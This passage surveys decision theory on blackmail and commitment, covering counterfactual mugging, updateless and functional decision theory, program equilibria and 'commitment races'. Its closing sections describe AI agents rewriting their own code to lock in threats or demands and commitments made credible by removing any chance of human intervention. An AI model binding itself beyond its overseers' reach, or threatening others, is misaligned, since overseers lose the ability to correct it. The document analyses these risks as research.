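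In these cases the countess cares about the baron's original program only because it helps her predict what he will do. The comment that opened the 2010 argument proposed a countess who cares about it for another reason. She pays a blackmailer only if he would threaten her even knowing that she would never pay, and only if nobody deliberately made him that way. So she pays a baron who was always vengeful but refuses one who made himself vengeful to get her money, even though the two may now be running identical code. A calm baron who can read her program will see that rewriting himself would get him −100, so he doesn't, and the payoffs stay at (0, 0).

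Someone objected in reply to this comment that any normal blackmailer could still blackmail such a countess. The answer was that most normal blackmailers don't threaten people they know will never pay, so they aren't irrational enough to collect from her.

This countess has to know how the baron came to be vengeful, and he may have destroyed the evidence. The fixed-code commenter thought she could still learn something about his original code from whatever he showed her, though possibly very little. If she can't tell the two kinds of vengeful baron apart, she has to treat them alike. Suppose she faces 100 barons. Some have always been vengeful, and the rest are calm and will make themselves vengeful only if they expect to profit from it. If she always pays, all 100 threaten her and she loses 1,000. If she always refuses, and they know it, the calm ones leave her alone and she loses 100 to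 each of the others. Refusing is better for her if fewer than ten barons were vengeful from the start.

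## 2009 to 2026: choosing policies so that no separate act of binding is needed

The baron knows before he makes his demand that he will later want to back down, so he has time to bind himself. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an agent who gets no such warning. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that it came up tails, then asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on whether you pay.

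Before the toss, someone who would pay can expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while someone who would refuse can expect nothing. After tails, paying just makes you $100 poorer. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. But you first hear of it after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign. Nesov also supposed that the coin lands tails in nearly all parallel branches of the universe, so you can't console yourself that another version of you collects the prize in one of them.

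Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend keeping the money, although both would have favoured accepting the deal beforehand. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki entry, describes this as dynamic inconsistency. Gauthier's revised test also favours refusing to pay, because a person who pays ends up $100 worse off than he would have been without the policy.

A commenter defended paying by imagining the other outcome. Suppose Omega says that the coin came up heads, and that you would have $10,000 if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and you can't be that sort of person unless you pay when the coin comes up tails. Someone else objected that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, since the coin has already landed.

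A symmetric version removes the luck. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone with a policy of paying is sure to gain $9,900, while someone who refuses gets nothing. This makes paying more attractive, but it doesn't settle Nesov's case, where half of the people with that policy end up worse off.

Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the expected value of a policy of paying is (1 − p) × $4,950, and that of a policy of refusing is p × $10,000. Paying is then the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Omega's arrival is not enough to dismiss No-mega, because a person who pays has set aside what he knows about the coin and needs some reason not to set aside what he knows about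 Omega too. A better reply in the comments was that, beforehand, a world with Omega is more likely than one that also has No-mega watching, and that a being with the opposite policy would be just as likely as No-mega.

### Deciding as a program that others can run

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed a way of choosing that leads an agent to pay Omega without any earlier commitment. Under this theory, later called updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that is best as judged from before it made its observations.

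The agent is a program, S, that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. It treats the world as a larger program that runs S at certain points, and considers what would happen in that program for each output S could return on this input. If a predictor elsewhere in the world computes what S would return on the same input, the agent's choice of output also determines the predictor's result.

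Wei Dai applied this to counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100 and still weights heads and tails equally after Omega tells it the result. The table uses Nesov's labels for the coin and assumes that Omega predicts perfectly.

| What S returns when told "tails" | Money if tails | Money if heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

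The difference is still $4,950, but the agent can calculate it after Omega has asked, even if it had never thought about such games before.

An agent of this kind can still learn from experience. In Wei Dai's example, the agent watches balls being drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and has to estimate the chance that the next one is red. After it has seen three red balls, its best estimate is 2/7, because in every run where it receives that input, two of the seven remaining balls are red. It can ignore the other runs because nothing in them depends on its answer to this input. In counterfactual mugging, it can't ignore the heads case, because what it receives on heads depends on its answer to tails.

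McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, it calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Before it looks at any input, the agent finds the mapping f* from inputs to outputs that maximizes the sum of M(f, E)U(E) over possible histories E of the world. Here M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to history E if it implements f, and U(E) is the value of that history. When the agent receives an input X, it returns f*(X).

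In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) develop a closely related theory, FDT, which holds that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one calculator shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, even though neither affects the other. But if both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink. An FDT agent takes account of connections like the shared calculation and ignores mere correlations like the shared color.

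Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a way to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself in time will commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but she will turn down a binding commitment not to smoke. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box and smoking, without requiring any commitment beforehand.

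Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses between policies instead of single acts. An agent using that version pays Omega for the same reason that a UDT agent does. An agent that accepted the coin's result as settled before considering its own possible outputs would keep the $100.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a case they credit to Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

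Under CDT, she should not pay once she is in the city, because she has nothing further to gain. She should not pay under EDT either, because learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. An agent who follows either theory can foresee in the desert that she won't pay, so she can't honestly say that she will, and the driver will probably leave her there.

An FDT agent pays the driver once she is safe in the city. She reasons that her decision procedure's output for that situation determines both whether she pays and what the driver detects. If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest people, those who would pay lose $10,990 on average, most of it from the 1% chance that the driver wrongly leaves them to die, while those who wouldn't pay lose $990,000 on average.

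Unlike Nesov's agent, the hitchhiker hears the terms before the driver decides, so if she can bind herself, she can do it in the desert. She also passes Gauthier's test, since she ends up alive and $1,000 poorer instead of dead. FDT differs from these approaches in holding that she needs no prior commitment.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who would pay the driver should also leave the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full. In their version of that problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the other box after seeing that both are full. In both cases the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 because someone expects her to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is because the driver has saved the agent's life, or because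 the imagined scenes are so different, and they put little trust in intuitions that vary in this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. Parfit had denied this inference, and they report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, also deny it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is not a strong candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if, by its own standards, people should stop using it as soon as possible.

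They also argue that an evidential theorist facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she expects seeing the contents to leave her worse off. An FDT agent does not need one, since she acts as she would have committed herself to act before looking.

### A blackmailer who holds the original code

Causal decision theorists could reply that the ability to bind itself is all an agent needs, if it can always do so in time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which an agent can't bind itself in time.

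The first, easier case involves an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can perfectly predict a program's behavior from its source code obtains a copy of the agent's code. The researcher also has a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The cautious researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

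Binding solves this problem if it comes early enough. Before the researcher takes the code, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher will then read the new program and leave it alone.

In retro-blackmail, the researcher obtains a copy of the agent's original code. The agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and works out what the original program would do with it.

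The CDT agent treats the copy's behaviour as something it can't influence. The table gives the agent's result in millions of dollars.

| | The copy would rewrite itself to refuse | The copy would not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites itself | 0 | −150 |
| The agent does not | 0 | −100 |

If the copy would rewrite itself, the researcher won't release the virus whatever the agent does, so rewriting gains the agent nothing. If the copy wouldn't, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and an agent that has made itself refuse to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Since rewriting can't help and may make things worse, the agent stays as it is. The copy runs the same program and reaches the same conclusion. The researcher therefore predicts that the agent will pay, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

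But the agent and its copy must make the same choice, so only two of the four results are possible. Either both rewrite themselves and the agent gets 0, or neither does and it gets −100. An agent that follows UDT compares these two results and makes sure that it will refuse. If the CDT agent were certain that its copy would not rewrite itself, it would pay up to $49 million to stop someone else from making it refuse.

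The rewriting comes too late because the researcher's forecast depends on the agent's original code, which the agent can no longer change. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent would decline to rewrite itself even before the researcher had obtained that code, if the agent expected the researcher to use it later. Any rewrite happens after the original program has started to run, so it cannot causally affect what that program was.

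Suppose an outsider then modifies the agent so that it refuses, in a way that nobody could have foreseen from the original code. The agent is now bound to refuse, but this doesn't protect it because the researcher is responding to its old strategy. The researcher still expects payment and releases the virus, and each loses $150 million. In the terms used for the baron's program, the researcher forecasts the agent's wide strategy, which includes any rewriting that its original program would do. An agent whose original program leads to refusal, with or without a rewrite, loses nothing.

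Precommitment lets a CDT agent do well in all problems where others predict its behavior after it rewrites itself, but not in those where they have already predicted it. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it makes itself cooperate, and both get 2. If it can only do so afterward, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, so it leaves itself unchanged, defects and gets 1.

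| Case | CDT agent that can bind itself | Agent that follows UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Binds itself in the desert and probably gets a lift | Probably gets a lift, and pays |
| Counterfactual mugging | Keeps the $100, unless an earlier commitment covers the case | Pays the $100 |
| Retro-blackmail | Does not rewrite itself, and pays $100 million | Would refuse, so receives no threat |

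Choosing policies instead of acts doesn't by itself remove the need for binding. An agent that ranked policies only by the future effects of adopting them would refuse to pay in the easier blackmail case but still pay in retro-blackmail. The causal version of Meacham's cohesive rule had the same limitation. UDT adds the idea that the agent's choice determines what its program returns everywhere, including in the copy. Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of this.

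Evidential theorists can also lose money to a blackmailer. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether it has happened asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent pays when asked, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. This policy loses $100.2 million on average (0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150), while always refusing loses only $0.6 million. FDT recommends refusing, since the scandal doesn't depend on what the agent's program returns.

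### Schwarz's case against FDT

Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, criticized it in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in this position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz finds this advice insane, because you have already received the threat and can no longer choose to avoid it.

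FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer predicts reliably enough. Suppose paying would cost you $1, ruin would cost you $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if he mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. If he were less accurate, FDT would also recommend paying. Schwarz's objection applies when the blackmailer is accurate enough to make refusing the better policy and you are one of the rare people he has misjudged.

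Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that FDT agents achieve more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure it. If we compare two people who have both received the threat, the one who pays does much better. FDT agents do better only if we also count the threats they never receive. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count them, but doesn't accept that this settles what the threatened person should do. An engineer would also have reason to avoid FDT in a world where someone punished FDT agents.

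Yudkowsky and Soares would call that world unfair, because it punishes agents for how they decide instead of for what they are predicted to do. They give the example of a predictor who rewards only people who always choose the alphabetically first option. Schwarz doubts that anyone can define "fair" so that FDT always does best on fair problems without assuming what is in dispute. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated FDT competing directly with other theories and argues that it also performs well in classical games. Such simulations face a similar difficulty, because their results depend on which problems the agents meet.

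A commenter called artifax answered that Schwarz's cases can't occur if the predictor is perfect, because nobody who would refuse ever receives the threat. If the predictor sometimes errs, artifax argued, the cases can occur but are rarer than those in which FDT helps. Schwarz replied that he had meant imperfect predictors and already accepted the point about averages. He would judge a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about.

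Another defence, by the LessWrong user dxu, is that a person who receives the threat can't assume he is real. He might be only a hypothetical person whom the blackmailer is considering, and he probably is if he would refuse. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. The defence seems weak when the blackmailer is an ordinary person, who can predict what someone will do without creating anyone who wonders whether he exists.

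In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children, which leaves him worse off than a CDT agent in his place. Artifax objected that the father must have reasoned in the same way about the grandfather, and so on without end, and that FDT at least makes it more likely that the descendants exist. But the man already exists, and unlike the agent in counterfactual mugging, he can't appeal to an earlier time when he would have accepted the gamble.

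Schwarz suggests that changing what an agent wants can provide most of the benefits of FDT. A CDT agent that is too proud to submit to blackmail acts on its own desires when it refuses, like the vengeful baron, and people who know this will rarely threaten it. Schwarz admits that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem almost never arises. Pride wouldn't help in retro-blackmail unless the agent had it from the start or its original program could be expected to acquire it.

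His remaining objection is to the mathematics. FDT requires working out what would happen if a certain function returned an output that it doesn't return, which is like working out what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They regard it as a technical problem, because mathematicians can reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false. But mathematicians' ability to do this doesn't give FDT a rule for doing it.

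### The bomb

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* restates a case devised by Will MacAskill that many critics consider decisive against FDT. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Omega, a predictor now long dead, put the bomb there if it predicted that you would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb, and otherwise left the box empty. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and no one will ever predict you again.

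FDT recommends taking the bomb. If that is your policy, Omega almost certainly left the box empty, and you avoid the cleaning. If your policy is to take the glitter, you will almost certainly have to clean. Judged in advance, the first policy is better unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as a few hours of cleaning. But you can see the bomb, so you know that following this policy will kill you.

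The usual reply, that a person with this policy will almost never be in this position, is true but doesn't tell the unlucky person what to do. One commenter suggested that you should assume you are a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction, so that your choice will spare the real you. Schmied's version doesn't mention a simulation, and he thinks supporters of FDT still have to say what a person should do if he really is there. He notes that in real life, anyone who saw the bomb should wonder whether he had misunderstood the situation or gone mad, since either is far more likely than an error by Omega. The example rules out both possibilities by stipulation.

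The bomb case has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. In each, the agent accepts a loss he can see because the policy of accepting it was best before he saw it. A person who pays Omega $100 after tails can't reject the bomb merely because his loss has become certain. He must either accept both recommendations or explain why he should follow the earlier policy when it means a small loss but not when it means his death.

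### Advice about what to have committed to

Schmied proposes keeping the recommendations of UDT and FDT while admitting that they look irrational at the time. He would treat the two theories as "commitment theory", an account of which commitments it is good to have made, and use ordinary decision theory to judge which choices are rational now. Everyone can agree that it would be good to have committed to refusing certain blackmailers. So a person should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Schmied calls this the "great commitment" and considers it good by definition.

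The person makes one general commitment and works out what it requires when Omega asks for $100, so she doesn't need to foresee each situation. This distinguishes the proposal from theories that evaluate particular dispositions or plans, which Schmied thinks will fail in cases nobody anticipated. He compares the commitment to resolving to get up early, and says that whether it could hold against a bomb is an empirical question. In his story, the person reaches for the glitter at the last moment but can't bring herself to betray her past self.

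This view is close to Parfit's claim that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Schmied thinks it should appeal to philosophers who find FDT absurd, since they can accept it without believing that anyone can affect the past or that taking the bomb is rational. He doesn't hold the view himself. He thinks these questions about reality are unavoidable in the end and that defenders of FDT are closer to the truth.

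Schmied's claim that his proposal gives the same practical advice as FDT holds only for people who have already made the commitment. Suppose someone has never thought about any of this when Omega appears and asks for $100. Under UDT, he should pay. Under Schmied's proposal, it would have been good to commit earlier, but committing now would only cost him $100.

In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, Wei Dai objected to the proposal to stop arguing over what "rational" means so that people will accept the recommendations more easily. Wei Dai considers the meaning of the word more important than the recommendations, and argues that what is rational is part of what we should do. On this view, it makes no sense to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational before ruling out the simpler account that we should always do what is rational.

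Schmied answered that he meant the proposal mainly as a way to talk to sceptics, who might accept a smaller claim before considering a larger one. He also suggested that rationality might have two parts, one concerned with choices and one with commitments. A commenter warned that this approach could win more support in the short run but leave people more confused in the long run, and asked whether he had tried it in conversation, which he had not.

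Retro-blackmail is another problem for the proposal. If a predictor studied a person before she committed herself, the commitment comes too late to change the prediction. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has predicted us that accurately. The predictor would have to distinguish someone who was going to make the great commitment from someone who was going to adopt FDT, and these people are almost identical.

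Schmied had originally allowed one exception for humans, that we should cooperate with agents elsewhere in the universe because their choices are correlated with ours. A commenter argued that this is only a prisoner's dilemma between similar agents, with added uncertainty, and doesn't require anyone to consider what they should have committed to long before. Schmied agreed and said he would change the footnote. Someone else pointed out that if we disregarded enough of what we have learned, we might no longer have reason to think that these agents share our values, which could change what cooperating with them requires. Schmied accepted that this could make a difference.

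He is probably right that nobody has a copy of a person's original program. But people often predict one another from past conduct, and those predictions can also be out of date. Suppose a blackmailer threatens a man because the man has always paid before, not knowing that he has privately resolved to refuse. Resolving earlier would not have prevented the threat if he had still kept the resolution to himself. The great commitment, read strictly, therefore doesn't require him to refuse, and if this is the last threat he will ever face and paying would harm him less than exposure, he should pay.

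## 2004 to 2026: when both sides can bind themselves

A resolution to refuse blackmail can't deter a blackmailer who hasn't heard of it. In the 2010 argument about the baron and the countess, one commenter said whoever precommits first wins. That is right in the simplest case, but it is less clear who counts as first when each can foresee what the other will do.

### What "first" means

Suppose the countess binds herself on Monday to refuse, and the baron binds himself on Tuesday, before her letter reaches him. She committed a day earlier, but he still threatens her, she refuses, and both end at −100. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem* therefore treats clock time as only a metaphor. Who comes first depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it chooses. The baron comes second if he already knows that she will refuse, whether he read it in a letter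 or predicted it a week before she decided.

Each of them can also decide in advance how to respond to such knowledge. Both kinds of baron in the table carry out their threats, but the flexible baron threatens the countess only if she will pay, while the stubborn baron threatens her regardless of what he knows. A flexible countess pays a baron who is certain to carry out his threat, and a stubborn countess never pays.

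| | Flexible countess | Stubborn countess |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible baron | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |
| Stubborn baron | (10, −10) | (−100, −100) |

If the countess's disposition is fixed, the baron never does better by being stubborn. He gains from it only if she finds out while she is still deciding whether to be stubborn herself, because she will then stay flexible and pay. She gains from being stubborn only if he finds out while he can still drop the threat. Two combinations are Nash equilibria, the one where only she is stubborn and the one where only he is, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. More foresight doesn't settle it either, because she could resolve to refuse even a baron who has resolved to threaten stubborn countesses, and he could resolve to disregard that resolution too.

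### How many countesses have to refuse

A baron often can't tell which kind of countess he faces. Suppose a share q of countesses are bound to refuse, and the rest pay whenever refusing would leave them worse off on average. A threat he is certain to carry out if refused then brings him 10 − 110q on average, so his gain falls to zero when one countess in eleven is bound.

He can tolerate more of them if he leaves exposure to a machine that acts only some of the time, as long as the chance that it acts stays above 10%, the countess's critical risk.

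| Chance of exposure after a refusal | Baron's average result | He profits if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 − 110q | 1/11, or 9% |
| 20% | 10 − 30q | 1/3, or 33% |
| 11% | 10 − 21q | 10/21, or 48% |

As the chance of exposure falls towards 10%, the limit on q rises towards one half. The certain threat does badly because it uses far more punishment than a price of 10 requires. If he kept the certain threat and raised his price to 99, unbound countesses would still pay, and he would again profit until almost half of all countesses were bound. The limit of one half depends on the assumption that exposure harms him and the countess equally. If the harm were only 10 to him and 100 to her, some threat would be profitable until ten in every eleven countesses were bound.

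This weakens the advice to always refuse. A countess whom the baron can recognize as bound is safe even if she is the only one. If he can't tell that she is bound, her resolution doesn't protect her until many other countesses have made the same one. When the baron threatens certain exposure, the threats stop once about one in eleven countesses is bound, but until then each refusal leaves her 90 worse off than paying would. When he threatens an 11% risk of exposure, refusing leaves her only 1 worse off on average than paying, but the threats don't stop until nearly half of all countesses are bound.

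Low-risk threats have a weakness, because the countess pays only if refusing raises the chance of exposure by more than 10 percentage points. If the baron's machine exposes 11% of those who refuse, a 1% chance that he will gossip after being paid makes paying pointless, whereas a certain threat would still work if that chance were almost 90%. Repeated demands also weaken a low-risk threat more. A countess who expects a second demand for 10 would rather face the 11% risk, but she would pay up to nine times if refusing made exposure certain. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, concludes that a threatener's restraint has to be as credible as his resolve, and that restraint is usually harder for a powerful country to prove.

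A government that declares it will never pay ransom for hostages wants kidnappers to recognize its citizens as people for whom nobody will pay. The declaration can protect them only if kidnappers know a victim's nationality before they seize him and don't expect his family or employer to pay instead. If they learn it afterwards, he is in the same position as the bound countess whom the baron failed to recognize. If they know it beforehand, they may choose victims from countries that pay. This reasoning can't establish how often kidnappers respond to such a policy.

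### Commitments that refer to each other

Crossed letters do damage because neither commitment depends on the other. Conditional commitments could avoid this, but they are hard to write. In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each promise to match the other's action could both cooperate or both defect. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both promises.

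Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoided the circle by letting players submit computer programs that can read each other's text. For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposed a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If both submit Tennenholtz's program, each gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

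The method works for other games too. Each program checks whether every other player has submitted the same text. If they have, it plays its part in an agreed outcome. If they haven't, it holds any deviator down to his threat point, which is the most he can be sure of getting when the others try to minimize his payoff. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome in which the players randomize independently and each gets at least his threat point.

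We can apply this to the blackmail game by letting the baron and the countess submit programs that choose among his four strategies and her two. He can guarantee himself no more than the 0 he gets by staying silent, because she can always refuse, and she can guarantee herself no more than −100, because he can always reveal. Programs can therefore support (10, −10), where she pays, and (0, 0), where she refuses and he stays silent. They can also support (0, −20), where she always pays and he still exposes her one time in ten. Since conditional commitments can make any of these outcomes stable, we can't use the theorem to predict whether she will be blackmailed.

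Kalai and colleagues generalized the idea from programs to commitment devices of any kind. They solve the problem of the two shops by having each device respond to the other side's device, not to the action that device produces. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise. If both hire flexible lawyers, the divorce is amicable, and neither spouse can gain by switching to a tough lawyer or acting without one, because the other's lawyer would turn aggressive. Commitment is voluntary, since either spouse can do without a lawyer and keep their choice of action private.

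Their theorem also covers outcomes that need a shared lottery. Suppose two people can each fight for a prize or give way. If only one fights, he gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. When they choose independently and each fights with the same probability, they can average at most 3⅛ each. If a fair coin decides who gives way, they average 5 each. They can replace the coin, and the trusted person who would toss it, by each sealing the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, under a contract that gives the prize to the first player if the numbers match and to the second if they don't. A player who picks his number at random makes the odds even, whatever number the other has chosen.

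With such lotteries, devices can support every achievable outcome that gives both players at least their threat points. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. They also note that there are so many equilibria that the players need a high degree of coordination to reach one. For example, a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office could sign many different contracts, but the sale happens only if both sign the same one, so in practice they have to talk first.

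### How much each side has to see

Tennenholtz's program defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its text. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call his equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, and so treat programs that behave the same way alike. They prove a folk theorem for such programs when the players share a source of random numbers, and show that without one the programs can't support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's can.

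Other programs search for proofs. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only when a valid proof guarantees that the opponent will too. Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's.

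All these programs depend on each player being able to read the other's code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing one's commitments or source code may be impractical. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, add that a player may see only part of the code, or the opponent may change it after the inspection. A baron could show the countess a program that is certain to reveal and then run one that is not. Some players also have private facts to protect. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the folk theorem to players who disclose what they know only if the other side's commitments meet their conditions, and who punish a deviator without disclosing anything.

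*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models the cases between full transparency and none. Each program receives a set of probabilities for what the opposing program might be. If these always identify the program exactly, the game is Tennenholtz's, and if they are the same whatever the opponent submits, it is the ordinary game. In the paper's experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when the more successful programs became more common.

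Cooperation is good for both players in that game, so the result doesn't show who would benefit from transparency in a case of blackmail. If the countess can read the baron's code but he can't read hers, he can bind himself to reveal the secret unless she pays, and she will pay. If he can read her code but she can't read his, she can bind herself to refuse, and he will leave her alone. If both can read everything, the outcome again depends on who adjusts to whom.

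### Commitment races

Kokotajlo's post describes what may happen when each side tries to make the other adjust. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whichever commits first can largely dictate the result, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the world or its opponents. They would do better if they all waited and learned more, but each does better by moving a little sooner.

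A hasty commitment can be disastrous even if its purpose is defensive. In *The Commitment Races problem*, two artificial agents alter themselves to resist and punish bullies, but they have different ideas of what bullying is. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. For example, if A and B have to divide 100 units, of which B can use at most 50, the Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of the maximum for both. If each insists on the solution that favours it, their demands add up to about 117. When the paper's two agents meet years later, each takes the other for a bully, and their commitments force them into war.

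Two agents can lock themselves into incompatible demands even if they agree about what is fair. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

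Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not see this coming, because they are under pressure to commit before they are wise enough to foresee the danger. One objection is that people seldom make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles. He answers that people also find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can alter its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks us to imagine that she could have made any commitment credible. He says he holds these views weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. The post has no model for estimating how often agents would race or how often their commitments would clash.

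Making a commitment impossible to undo also makes any mistake in it permanent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that some commitments by AI agents may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate decisions to machines when they want others to believe their commitments. But it accepts that an agent who carefully uses the ability to commit generally gains by having it.

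### Proposed remedies

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, recommends that a party facing very powerful opponents lock itself into retaliating against threats before it works out in detail what the other side will do ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). The post argues that an opponent who sees this commitment will have no reason to threaten the party. The post's author later added an update expressing doubt, and three days after that reported a potentially fatal flaw. If both sides commit before they look, both commit in ignorance, which is how commitments come to clash in the first place. The author now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sets of demands from turning into a disaster.

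Schlegel and Sun consider agents who can verifiably forget. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories or blocks chosen future ones. Other players can see the agent take it. Secure computer hardware might do the same for a program. A countess who was sure to forget any demand as soon as she heard it would be in the same position as one who had left for an unknown address. She would be safe only if the baron saw her take the pill before he bound himself.

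Another remedy is a compulsory waiting period. Each commitment would remain provisional for a fixed time, after which each party would confirm or withdraw its own in light of what the others had done. The two systems that had both demanded 60% could then back down. Such a rule needs an authority that can enforce it on everyone, and it may start a new race to confirm first.

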